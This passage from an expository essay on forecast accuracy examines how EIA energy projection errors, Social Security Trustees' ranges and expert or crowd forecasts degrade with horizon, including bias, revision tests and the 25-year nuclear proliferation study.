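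O'Neill and Desai also found that a good record can depend on luck. The average error in energy consumption projections ten to thirteen years ahead was only about 4%. But GDP projections were more than 15% too high and energy intensity projections more than 15% too low, so the two errors mostly cancelled. An interval based on the 4% would be too narrow if the errors stopped cancelling.

The tests give good reason to prefer past errors to scenarios for setting the width of forecast ranges, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 18 quantities. The tests covered only 11 outlooks, and only 5 of those had nine-year projections that could be checked against outcomes. Many of the quantities move together, and the 2008 financial crisis and the shale boom affected most of them. Kaack and colleagues treated the errors as independent in their significance tests, which probably made the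 results look more certain than they were. They also warn that a normal distribution may underestimate the chance of extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasting.

### How fast the errors grew

Kaack and colleagues recommended that EIA publish the standard deviations of its errors, and the agency did so in its 2022 retrospective. The figures below come from that edition because the newer *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) replaces the error tables with charts and a data file. Prices are adjusted for inflation, and their errors are in logs.

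| | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | Growth exponent, years 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.123 | 0.75 |
| Total energy consumption | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.56 |
| Coal consumption | 0.053 | 0.214 | 0.413 | 0.616 | 0.89 |
| Natural gas price for power plants | 0.215 | 0.530 | 0.660 | 0.493 | 0.47 |
| Oil price | 0.206 | 0.617 | 0.808 | 0.515 | 0.60 |

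The last column comes from fitting a power law in which the standard deviation is proportional to hᵇ, where h is the horizon. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope b. An exponent of 0.5 matches the square-root rule, and a mistaken trend produces an exponent of 1.

Errors in prices and total energy consumption grew fairly close to the square-root rule over the first ten years, while errors in electricity sales and coal consumption grew faster. Applying the rule to the one-year error in electricity sales gives an expected error of 0.051 at ten years, but the actual error was 0.086. For coal, the expected error was 0.168 and the actual error was 0.413. Extending the electricity fit to fifteen years raises its exponent to 0.80. The electricity figures also match the formula for an estimated trend, s²(h + h²/n), if n is about 4, as though EIA had estimated the trend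 from only four years of data.

The exponent measures how quickly precision falls, but not how precise the forecasts are at short horizons. Oil prices have a lower exponent than electricity sales, yet their one-year error is about thirteen times as large. If a new outlook projected electricity sales of 5,000 TWh in ten years, the 80% range would be about 4,500 to 5,620 TWh. If it projected an oil price of $80 a barrel, the range would be about $28 to $225. A single rule such as "add 20% per decade" would give a range far too wide for electricity sales and far too narrow for oil prices.

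### Where the standard deviations mislead

**The error figures for long horizons come from few outlooks.** Based on publication dates, 28 outlooks could contribute to the one-year figures, 19 to the ten-year figures and 14 to the fifteen-year figures. Those 14 are not independent, because their forecast periods overlap. The outcomes run from 1993 to 2021, which is too short for two separate fifteen-year periods.

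A range based on a few past errors can be far too narrow, as EIA's coal projections show. In early 2007, a planner using the outlooks since 1994 would have had four ten-year errors, all between −11% and −3%. Their standard deviation was 3.6%, which gives an 80% range of about 5% on either side of a new projection. The ten-year coal projection in the 2007 outlook turned out to be 78% too high. EIA attributes the faster fall in coal use mainly to cheap shale gas and, later, to environmental rules. The planner could not have predicted either from the four earlier errors.

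Later estimates of the error can also differ a lot from earlier ones. Kaack and colleagues used outlooks from 1982 onwards and outcomes up to 2015, and estimated the standard deviation of ten-year errors for coal consumption at 0.190. EIA started with the 1994 outlook, added outcomes up to 2021, and estimated it at 0.413. The two estimates for electricity sales were much closer, at 0.080 and 0.086. A range is therefore worth recalculating with different starting and ending years before anyone relies on it.

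**Standard deviation omits shared bias.** It measures how far errors are from their own average, not from zero. If three projections are 40%, 45% and 50% too low, the standard deviation is only 5 percentage points, although the average miss is 45%.

EIA's projections of solar generation missed by 46.2% on average, and about four-fifths of them were too low. But the standard deviation of the errors fell from 0.123 at one year to 0.060 at ten and 0.002 at fourteen. The last figure is so small because only the 2007 and 2008 outlooks had fourteen-year projections that had come due, and their errors were almost identical. A planner who built an interval from it would have been nearly certain about one of EIA's least accurate series.

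Relative errors made the problem worse because underestimates bunch together near −100%. Projecting a tenth of the actual output gives an error of −90%, and projecting a twentieth gives −95%. These differ by only five percentage points, while the natural-log errors are −2.3 and −3.0. Log errors are therefore better suited to forecasts of anything that may grow many times over.

Oil prices show a milder version of the same problem. The standard deviation of their projection errors peaks at nine years and then falls, but this doesn't mean that oil prices are easier to forecast fifteen years ahead than nine. The first five outlooks with fifteen-year projections in the record, from 1994 to 1998, were all between 45% and 73% too low, so their errors were more alike but still large.

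One remedy is to use the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which measures distance from zero. For coal at ten years, using log errors, this widens the 80% range around a projection of 100 from 69–146 to 59–169. The wider range allows for another bias of similar size without requiring the planner to assume that the past bias will continue.

Moving the central estimate as well makes sense when the bias has a known cause that still applies. EIA assumes that tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress extended the credits for wind and solar several times, which contributed to the low projections. A planner who expected further extensions would have had good reason to raise the solar projection. Past errors in one direction are not a good enough reason on their own, because the bias can reverse, as it did for total energy consumption.

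**Errors in the level of GDP grow with the horizon, even though errors in its average growth rate do not.** For GDP, EIA reports errors in average yearly growth since the start of each outlook. Their standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points at both one and five years, 1.0 at ten and 0.8 at fifteen. These convert to errors in the level of GDP of roughly 1%, 5.5%, 10% and 12%, the same pattern as in Müller and Watson's growth forecasts. A planner estimating tax revenue or electricity demand in a particular year needs the error in the level.

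### Scenarios in the 2026 outlook

EIA now discourages people from reading its main projection as a forecast. In its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the Reference case has become the Counterfactual Baseline, which "should not be regarded as the most likely of the cases". The agency's administrator describes the outlook as a tool for exploring alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". The outlook includes ten other cases, and EIA assigns no probability to any of the eleven.

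This makes the projections harder to mistake for forecasts, but it leaves planners without a range they can use. In EIA's eleven cases, US electricity consumption grows by 0.9 to 1.6% a year through 2050, when the highest case is about a fifth above the lowest. Past errors in projections of electricity sales imply an 80% range whose top is 37% above its bottom after only fifteen years. A utility that treated the eleven cases as the full range of possibilities would therefore probably plan for too little variation.

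Scenarios can be too narrow even when EIA designs them to explore a particular uncertainty. EIA acknowledges that in some years natural gas production exceeded the projection in a case that already assumed plentiful resources and fast technical progress. Scenarios still help readers see what would drive an outcome, which they cannot learn from a list of past errors. Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing both.

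The outlook's figures for AI-related demand need particular care. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) puts electricity use by servers in US data centres, excluding cooling, at 446 to 818 TWh in 2050, or 22 to 33% of all electricity used in commercial buildings. The top of the range comes from the High Electricity Demand case, in which AI servers make up more than 60% of installed servers by 2050, compared with about 30% in the baseline, according to EIA's case descriptions. Unlike the high case, the baseline also assumes that the average server's power draw falls by 10% every three years after 2040, beyond historical improvements in efficiency.

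The baseline is essentially the bottom of the range, and the high figure is 84% above it. None of the eleven cases assumes that AI demand falls short of expectations or that efficiency improves much faster than in the baseline, so the range leaves out unexpectedly low electricity use. A planner who took the midpoint, 632 TWh, as the best estimate would give the high case a weight that EIA did not.

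An empirical prediction interval can't yet replace this range. EIA first reported server electricity use separately in its 2026 outlook, so there are no past projections of it to check. The published errors for other quantities cover forecast horizons of up to fifteen years, well short of 2050.

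## What pension projections show about ranges that are too narrow

Forecasters usually have no past errors at a 75-year horizon from which to build a range. The trustees of Social Security, the US programme that pays retirement and disability benefits, face this problem every year when they assess whether the programme can cover its costs for the next 75 years. Since 2003 they have used simulations to put probabilities on their projections. The earlier ranges are now old enough to compare with later estimates and, in a few cases, with outcomes.

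Two of the Social Security Trustees' figures get most of the attention. The actuarial balance is roughly the average gap between income and cost over 75 years, as a percentage of taxable payroll (earnings subject to Social Security tax). The depletion date is when the programme's reserves run out and income covers only part of the promised benefits. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) puts the balance at −4.42%, down from −3.82% a year earlier, and the depletion date at 2034, unchanged.

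### How the Trustees build their ranges

The headline figures use "intermediate" assumptions, which are the Trustees' best estimates of factors such as birth rates, death rates and wages. The Trustees also work out a low-cost scenario, in which every assumption moves in the direction that saves money, and a high-cost scenario, in which every assumption moves the other way. They don't assign a probability to either scenario.

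The probabilities come from the 5,000 simulations. For each variable, an equation links this year's value to earlier ones and adds random variation of the size seen in the past. The equations use between 25 and more than 100 years of data, depending on the variable. Since 2021, the model has also drawn a separate long-run average for each key variable in each simulation. It then calculates the programme's finances in each simulation, and the 95% range covers the middle 95% of the results.

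| 2026 report | Low-cost | Intermediate | High-cost | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion date | 2048 | 2034 | 2032 | 95% range: 2032–2039 |
| Cost in 2100, % of taxable payroll | 13.0 | 20.0 | 32.5 | Median: 20.5 |

The median simulation gives an actuarial balance of −4.38%. The 95% range for the balance lies inside the range between the two scenarios, partly because the balance covers many years and few simulated futures stay unusually expensive throughout.

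The simulations vary births, deaths, immigration, inflation, wages, unemployment, interest rates and disability. They hold fixed tax and benefit law, the equations, and several kinds of behaviour, such as retirement and labour force participation. They also centre every variable on its intermediate assumption. If the Social Security Trustees are wrong about long-run fertility, for example, the whole distribution is in the wrong place, and the random long-run averages allow for only some of that error. The Trustees warn that the true range might be larger. In their *2010 Trustees Report* (2010), they more bluntly told readers to treat the simulated range as the "minimum plausible variation".

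A pair of scenarios can give about the same range for total cost as a simulation, yet use ranges for the individual inputs that are much too narrow. Suppose nine independent inputs affect cost equally, each adding a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the total is then √9 = 3, and its 95% range is about 5.9 on either side. A scenario that moves all nine inputs in the same direction reaches 5.9 when each has moved by only 0.65. A single input, such as life expectancy or fertility, stays within 0.65 standard deviations of its average only about half the time, so the scenarios' range for it misses about half the outcomes. Planners often borrow one input from such a scenario, and they need a wider range for it.

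### Comparing the 2010 ranges with later estimates

The Social Security Trustees' *Stochastic Projections*, an appendix to the 2010 report, gave an 80% range for the actuarial balance of −3.12% to −1.00% and a 95% range of −3.75% to −0.51%. The intermediate estimate was −1.92%. The 2026 balance is −4.42%, well outside the 95% range. This shortfall is 2.3 times the 2010 intermediate estimate and the largest since 1977, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

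This comparison is unfair to the 2010 range for two reasons. The 75-year window moves forward each year and adds another distant year with a large deficit, so the balance worsens even if every projection comes true. Congress has also changed the law, which the simulations did not model. *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) splits every yearly revision by cause. The table adds up its figures for the 16 reports since 2010.

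| Cause of revision, 2011–2026 | Total effect (points) | Reports in which it lowered the balance | Reports in which it raised the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted window | −0.91 | 16 | 0 |
| Law and regulation | −0.56 | 6 | 2 |
| Population data and assumptions | −1.08 | 12 | 3 |
| Economic data and assumptions | −0.42 | 11 | 4 |
| Disability data and assumptions | +0.36 | 2 | 10 |
| Methods and programme data | +0.09 | 8 | 7 |

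Removing the first two rows changes the 2026 balance from −4.42% to −2.95%, which is near the bottom of the 2010 report's 80% range but still inside it. The range therefore did not fail within 16 years. But −2.95% is still an estimate, and 59 of the original 75 years have yet to happen.

The 2010 report does better against the few real outcomes available. It gave a 95% range of 129% to 336% for reserves at the start of 2025 as a share of that year's cost. The Social Security Trustees put reserves at $2,721 billion and cost at $1,609 billion, a ratio of 169%, which is within that range. The 2010 report also projected that cost would reach 15.5% of taxable payroll in 2025, and it reached 15.2%. These are good results at fifteen years, but nearly all the workers and pensioners of that period were already alive in 2010.

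The Trustees have changed their ranges most for the later years. In 2010 they put the 95% range for cost 75 years ahead at 13.0% to 24.4% of payroll. The scenarios in their 2026 report run from 13.0% to 32.5% at the same horizon. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Actuarial Status* (2026) describes these scenarios as roughly matching the simulated 95% range. If so, the range is now about 1.7 times as wide as it was in 2010. The Trustees wrote in 2010 that refinements to the model were more likely to widen the range than narrow it.

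A rival forecast gives another idea of how much the early simulations left out. In June 2015 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes its own projections for Congress, put the 75-year shortfall at 4.4% of payroll, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The Trustees' figure that year was 2.68%. The gap of 1.7 points is as large as the distance from the median to the bottom of the 2010 report's 95% range. Both agencies were looking at the same programme in the same year, so the gap came mainly from their assumptions and methods. (The Trustees' arrival at a similar number in 2026 doesn't prove the CBO right, since part of their increase came from later laws and a later window.)

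### Why the depletion date barely moved

The projected depletion date stayed between 2033 and 2035 in all fifteen reports from 2012 to 2026, while the estimated shortfall grew. Someone who followed only the date would have thought the forecast was stable.

Part of the explanation is the horizon. The depletion date was about twenty years away in 2012 and is eight years away now, while the balance always covers the next 75 years. In 2026 the Trustees lowered their long-run fertility assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, which reduced the balance by 0.35 points, more than any other assumption did. The change has almost no effect on the depletion date, because children born in the next few years won't be paying much payroll tax by 2034. The Social Security Administration adds that lower immigration and a tax cut also affected the date, but a better short-term economic outlook largely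 offset their effects.

The other reason is that the reserves are falling fast by the time they run out. The Social Security Administration's *Fiscal Year Operations and Projections* puts total costs at about $16.1 trillion over the eight fiscal years to 2033. If costs were 1% higher, the reserves would be about $160 billion smaller at the end of that period. But they are shrinking by about $360 billion a year by then, so they would run out only about half a year sooner. In the low-cost scenario, reserves shrink by only about $50 billion in 2035, and $160 billion would last three years at that pace. This is why the 95% range extends five years after 2034 but only two years before it.

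In general, the error in the date when a level crosses a threshold is roughly the error in the level divided by how fast the level is moving. When the level is moving fast, a forecast can therefore give a precise date even if it is imprecise about almost everything else. In the pension projections, the date was also much less certain when it was further off. The 2010 report gave a 95% range of 2030 to 2055.

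### Errors that ran in one direction

Testing a projection's accuracy requires comparing it with the outcome, rather than with the next projection. *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts* (Kashin, King and Soneji, 2015) makes this comparison, which it says nobody had done systematically before. It finds that errors in the financial projections were roughly unbiased until about 2000. After that, nearly all the errors made Social Security look financially healthier than it turned out to be.

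Kashin, King and Soneji's companion paper, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts*, gives the average errors in forecasts of cost as a share of taxable payroll. In reports from 1978 to 1999, forecasts were 0.05 percentage points too high one year ahead and 0.10 points too high five years ahead. In reports from 2000 on, they were 0.52 points too low one year ahead and 1.38 points too low five years ahead.

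Life expectancy shows the problem more clearly, because it changes smoothly and ought to be easy to forecast. Every report from 1982 to 2010 underestimated men's life expectancy in 2010. The 2005 report forecast that men aged 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years, and the outcome was 17.9. Forecasts for men improved as the target year approached, but forecasts of 2005 life expectancy for women aged 65 got worse between the 2000 and 2005 reports, even though the horizon had shrunk from five years to zero.

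The ranges for life expectancy also did badly. Only one of the 29 ranges for male life expectancy at 65 in 2010 contained the outcome. Every range for 2010 made after 2000 missed, for both sexes, at birth and at 65. Forecasts of legal immigration were much better, and their ranges seemed about right.

The ranges came from the low-cost and high-cost scenarios, not the simulations, and a scenario can miss often on one input while being reasonable for the total. All 29 ranges also concern a single outcome, so the 28 misses are closer to one long mistake than to 28 separate ones. Most of the five-year cost forecasts that had come due by then were for 2008 or later, when a deep recession cut taxable payroll. Kashin and colleagues accept that bad luck might explain the cost errors taken alone, but not the errors in life expectancy, which began earlier.

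Much of the forecast error arose because death rates began falling faster. Among 85-year-old men, they fell by 0.3% a year in the 1990s and by 2.6% a year in the following decade. The actuaries' method adapted slowly because it moved gradually from recent rates of decline towards long-run rates that they chose by judgement. Kashin and colleagues also concluded from confidential interviews that the actuaries had resisted changing their assumptions because they wanted to protect the forecasts from political pressure. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

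Meyerson (2015) reports in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, a briefing for Congress, that the actuaries answered the 2015 papers in several notes. Their defence was already clear in 2013, when they replied to earlier work by King and Soneji. Actuarial Eye (2013) quotes them as saying that the critics' results were "within the range of reasonable uncertainty" in the Trustees' report and "should cause no alarm". They also pointed to mistakes in the critics' figures, such as five-year death probabilities labelled as one-year ones.

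The actuaries' reply was reasonable about the programme's finances. Meyerson notes that King and Soneji's own life expectancy projections would have brought depletion forward by only two years. But the reply doesn't justify the life expectancy ranges, which repeatedly missed in the same direction. A trustee then in office, writing for the Mercatus Center, called the critics' facts "essentially correct" but rejected many of their interpretations, and that judgement seems about right.

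Forecasters can often be more precise about the effect of a policy than about the future in which it will operate. Kashin and colleagues found that 42% of the actuaries' estimates of what a proposed reform would do were smaller than the average forecasting error since 2000, and concluded that the errors swamp the estimates. That conclusion goes too far, because an error that affects the projections both with and without the reform mostly cancels when the actuaries subtract one from the other. If the true shortfall is a point worse than projected, a tax rise worth one point still closes about one point of it.

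### The revision test

Kashin and colleagues had to wait years for outcomes. A planner can look for bias much sooner by checking how a forecast changes. If a forecast is the average of everything the forecaster thinks possible, it already includes any change that the forecaster expects. Writing Fₜ for the forecast made in year t, and averaging over everything that might be learned in the next year,

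expected value of (Fₜ₊₁ − Fₜ) = 0

Revisions to a forecast should be unpredictable. If the last several were all downwards and the next one probably will be too, the forecaster should already have lowered the forecast. This test can be applied before the outcome is known, so it suits AI forecasts, many of which have target dates that are still far off.

More than half of the fall in the actuarial balance, from +0.02% in 1983 to −4.42%, comes from the shifting window, which is predictable by design and doesn't reflect poor judgement. Excluding the effects of the window and changes in law, the balance fell in 9 of the 16 reports since 2010 and rose in 7. The average revision was −0.07 points, with a standard error of 0.05, which is weak evidence of bias.

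Revisions from two of the four causes ran mostly in opposite directions, which the total does not show. Population revisions lowered the balance 12 times and raised it 3 times. Disability revisions raised it 10 times and lowered it twice, and all ten increases came in a row, as new claims stayed unusually low. If increases and decreases were equally likely, splits at least this lopsided would each occur about 4% of the time. With four causes examined, one such split could easily be luck, but two are harder to attribute to luck.

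Fertility is the clearest case. The Social Security Trustees lowered their long-run assumption in 2020 and again in 2024. In 2025 they kept it but delayed the year when fertility reaches it, which lowered projected births for the next 25 years, and in 2026 they lowered the assumption again. A planner could have suspected in 2024 that more cuts were coming, decades before anyone could check the long-run rate. An even earlier hint came from Kashin and colleagues, who found that the 2010 report overestimated that year's fertility by 0.15 children per woman.

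Revisions can also show whether a range is too narrow. Unpredictable revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The squares of all the revisions made until the outcome is known should therefore add up, on average, to the variance implied by the original range. The 2010 report's 95% range for the balance was 3.24 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.83 and a variance of 0.68. Excluding the effects of changes in the projection window and the law, the squares of the 16 revisions since then already add up to 0.69, and the outcome is not yet known.

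In 16 years, the Trustees' revisions have thus reached the total expected over 75. A reasonable share by now would be between a fifth and three-fifths of that total, depending on how long shocks last and how heavily the balance discounts later years. To match the revisions, the 2010 range would have had to be about 1.3 to 2.2 times as wide. This estimate is rough because it rests on few revisions, each for a slightly later window, but it agrees with the Trustees' own widening of the range for distant costs. Leaving out changes in methods and programme data reduces the sum to 0.41, which is just about consistent with the original range. Much of the excess therefore came from changes to the model, which the simulations had held fixed.

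A sound forecaster can revise in the same direction many times in a row. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, so its probability within ten years is 18.3%. If a year passes without it, the probability that it happens by the original date falls to 16.6%. If it happens, the probability jumps to 100%. A sound forecaster will therefore revise down by 1.7 points 98% of the time, and the rare large increase offsets these small reductions. For events like this, counting how many revisions go each way is misleading, and only the average revision over many such forecasts is informative.

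A run of errors in the same direction also doesn't show how far to move the forecast. Lower death rates than expected worsened the balance in the 2013 report, and higher death rates than expected improved it in the 2019 report. A planner who assumed that life expectancy would keep being underestimated, and raised the forecast to match, would have overshot within a few years. As with EIA's errors, planners should move the central estimate only for a known cause that still applies, such as a fertility assumption that lags behind the data.

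## How human forecasters do from one year to twenty-five

EIA and the Social Security actuaries work from models, and both have decades of old projections to check. Many policy questions, such as whether a country will test a nuclear weapon within ten years, have neither a model nor a record of past forecasts. Planners rely on expert judgement for these questions, so they need to know how quickly it gets worse at longer horizons.

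### Why old forecasts are hard to score

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts, so in 2019 Muehlhauser studied past ones on its behalf. People have published long-range forecasts for decades, but he found very few in a form that anyone can learn from.

Vague wording makes forecasts hard to check, but even precise forecasts can be uncheckable. A 1967 forecast said about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

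Few of the old exercises compared the forecasts with a baseline, such as a straight-line trend or a poll of educated non-experts, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Often nobody planned to check the forecasts, which gave the forecasters little reason to aim for accuracy. Even when one method clearly did better, the study design rarely made it possible to tell why. Muehlhauser also doubted whether results from one set of questions would apply to the questions a grantmaker asks.

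Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but the researchers created a further problem by treating every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. He advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

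### From a few months to five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults in his Expert Political Judgment project, whose main results appeared in 2005. He asked experts for numerical probabilities on precisely worded questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. The notes to the review on Open Philanthropy's site reproduce the scores, in which "long-term" mostly means three to five years.

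| | Calibration error, 1–2 years (lower is better) | Calibration error, long-term | Resolution, 1–2 years (higher is better) | Resolution, long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

The experts' probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points at one to two years and 16 points at the longer horizons (the square root of their calibration error). Their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the short horizons and 13% at the long ones.

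Expert accuracy in Tetlock's data fell only slightly as the forecast horizon lengthened. The experts were already doing poorly at one year, and by three to five years they had lost their small advantage in resolution over non-experts. People often cite Tetlock's later statement that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" as proof that long-range forecasting fails, but it describes this small decline.

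Economic growth becomes hard to predict even sooner. *How Far Ahead Can We Forecast?* examined professional GDP forecasts for 18 developed countries from 1989 to 2004 and found they had little value more than 18 months ahead.

Tetlock's next tournament, the Good Judgment Project, provides more detailed data on the first year. Its organisers reported accuracy as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happens than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5. "Superforecasters", whom the project had chosen for their strong records, scored well above 0.5 and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

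Muehlhauser notes that these results are compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining fairly slowly beyond a year, but they are also compatible with a fast decline. Most of the project's forecasts were for only one to six months ahead, so its data can't show how accurate superforecasters are at five years.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that have now come due

The best evidence at longer horizons comes from a side project of Tetlock's early work. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022.

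Each round covered 21 possible nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. There were 40 border questions, and nine of the border changes they asked about happened within 25 years. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" rows show the score of someone who always forecast the true frequency for that horizon, which nobody could have known in advance.

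| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation:** how often it happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Border changes:** how often they happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

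Over all three horizons, proliferation experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-experts. With each extra year of horizon, the average error grew by 0.002 on proliferation and by 0.005 on borders.

Part of that growth would have occurred even if the forecasters had lost no skill, because a longer window includes more events. For that reason alone, the base rate's score on proliferation rises from 0.02 to 0.10. Forecasters' improvement on the base rate is therefore more informative. On proliferation, the experts' error was lower than the base rate's by about two-thirds at ten years and by half at 25. At five years they only matched it, but by then just one country in the sample had tested a weapon. On borders, both groups' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years but only about an eighth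 lower at 25. These proportions are rough because the published scores have two decimals. They suggest that skill on borders had mostly gone by 25 years, while much of the experts' skill on proliferation remained.

The average probabilities show the same pattern. Proliferation experts gave 58% to the event that happened within five years and 3% to those that didn't. At 25 years they gave 72% and 9%, so the gap grew slightly, from 55 points to 63. Among non-experts forecasting on borders, it shrank from 33 points to 27.

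All the groups were well calibrated on average, so the proliferation experts' advantage came almost entirely from resolution. Their forecasts accounted for about 59% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 30% for non-experts and 13% for the experts in Tetlock's earlier work, who forecast three to five years ahead. The two projects differ too much for an exact comparison, but the choice of question seems to have mattered more than the horizon.

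When proliferation experts put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would instead exaggerate the danger that made their field important. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested a bomb nine years later. Results for proliferation and border changes may differ because building a bomb requires known engineering steps, while political science has no comparable account of what makes a border move.

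If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance within five years compounds to 36% within ten and 67% within 25. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more gave longer-range estimates below the compounded figure, and proliferation experts came closest to it. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters stayed too close to their first answer.

A 25-year forecast below the figure compounded from a five-year forecast is not always an error, because a forecaster who is unsure of the underlying risk should end up below that figure. Suppose a forecaster thinks a country is equally likely to have no weapons ambitions or to have a 40% chance of testing in any five-year period. The five-year forecast is 20%, which compounds to 67% over 25 years. Compounding each possibility separately and averaging the results gives the correct forecast of 46%.

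**Averaging several people's answers** improved accuracy at every horizon and helped most at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed to combine information held by different people, did best at five and ten years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that long-range disagreements are mostly random noise. If so, a planner gains more from averaging several people's forecasts about 2050 than from looking for a single best forecaster.

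### How much the 25-year results can support

The study was never a priority for Tetlock, and its methods reflect that. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 were proliferation experts. In 1997 there were 11 proliferation experts and nine experts on borders. In both years, the forecasters classified their own expertise and spent about a minute on each country.

They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding down to zero any probability that seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it hides the difference between a 4% risk and a negligible one, which can matter a great deal to a planner.

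Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that forecasters had a reasonable chance of predicting well. They looked for events that would happen in 5 to 25% of cases over 25 years, and they left out countries such as Iceland because including them would have made the task too easy. The results therefore apply to slow-moving questions with a known list of candidates, and don't show how accurate forecasts of world politics are on average.

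The number of separate events is smaller still. The 25-year proliferation results rest on five "yes" outcomes from only three countries, because both rounds asked about Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. Seven of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. The significance tests treated the 5-, 10- and 25-year answers about the same country as separate observations, which makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is.

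Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to 100 years. On the curve, forecasts about borders become as bad as always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, just after 50 years, while proliferation experts still do better than that at 100 years. Neither result deserves much weight, because the curve eventually rises to a Brier score of 1, whereas a forecaster who fell back on the correct base rate would never score worse than 0.25. Beating 0.25 is also easy for rare events, since always answering with the base rate scored 0.17 for borders at 25 years.

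### Separating horizon from difficulty

Two public websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, have collected far more forecasts than Tetlock did, mostly from hobbyists and mostly over shorter horizons. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous analyst niplav, compares about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus with about 44,000 from PredictionBook. The results seem to conflict, because forecasts made further ahead were slightly less accurate on Metaculus but slightly more accurate on PredictionBook.

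Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found the same oddity in PredictionBook's data. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts made less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those made more than five years ahead. Lower scores are better, so taken literally, this would mean that people predict the distant future more accurately than the near future.

The likely explanation is that people ask different kinds of questions at different horizons. Suppose forecasters score 0.20 one month ahead and 0.24 six months ahead on a hard question about interest rates, where lower scores are better. On an easy question about a country's population, they score 0.01 one year ahead and 0.04 three years ahead. Accuracy falls with distance on each question. But pooling the questions gives an average score of 0.22 for forecasts made less than a year ahead and 0.025 for the rest, so the distant forecasts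 look more accurate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

To separate the two effects, niplav compared the data in three ways. In the first two rows of the table, a positive correlation means accuracy gets worse with distance.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | Correlation +0.02 | Correlation −0.02 |
| Short-range questions against long-range questions | Correlation −0.01 (could easily be chance) | Correlation −0.05 |
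| Earlier against later forecasts on the same question | Brier score worsens by 0.0030 per day of distance | Brier score worsens by 0.0025 per day of distance |

Once the question is held fixed, the two sites agree that forecasts get worse with distance. (The PredictionBook figure in the last row covers only questions with at least ten forecasts, because the rest gave nonsensical results.)

The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size. At those daily rates, Brier scores would pass 1, the worst possible value, in little over a year. Half of the forecasts on each site were made within about four months of the answer, so the data provide little evidence about longer periods. When niplav tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become almost worthless, the pooled Metaculus data gave 3.6 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. The Metaculus sample is also smaller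 than it sounds, because it repeatedly samples the site's combined forecast on only 557 questions.

Comparing forecasts made at different times on the same question shows how much a planner would gain by waiting to answer, but not whether events in a distant month are harder to predict than events in a nearby one. In January, the question "Will this happen by 31 December?" covers twelve months of unknown future. By the start of December it covers one, and forecasters already know what happened in the other eleven.

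The accuracy of forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff also did not vary much with horizon. A 2022 review by Prieto, quoted by Rethink Priorities, offers a plausible reason: staff may avoid writing long-range forecasts about things that look especially hard to predict. If so, an organisation that judged its long-range skill from such a record would be too confident on long-range questions it hadn't chosen.

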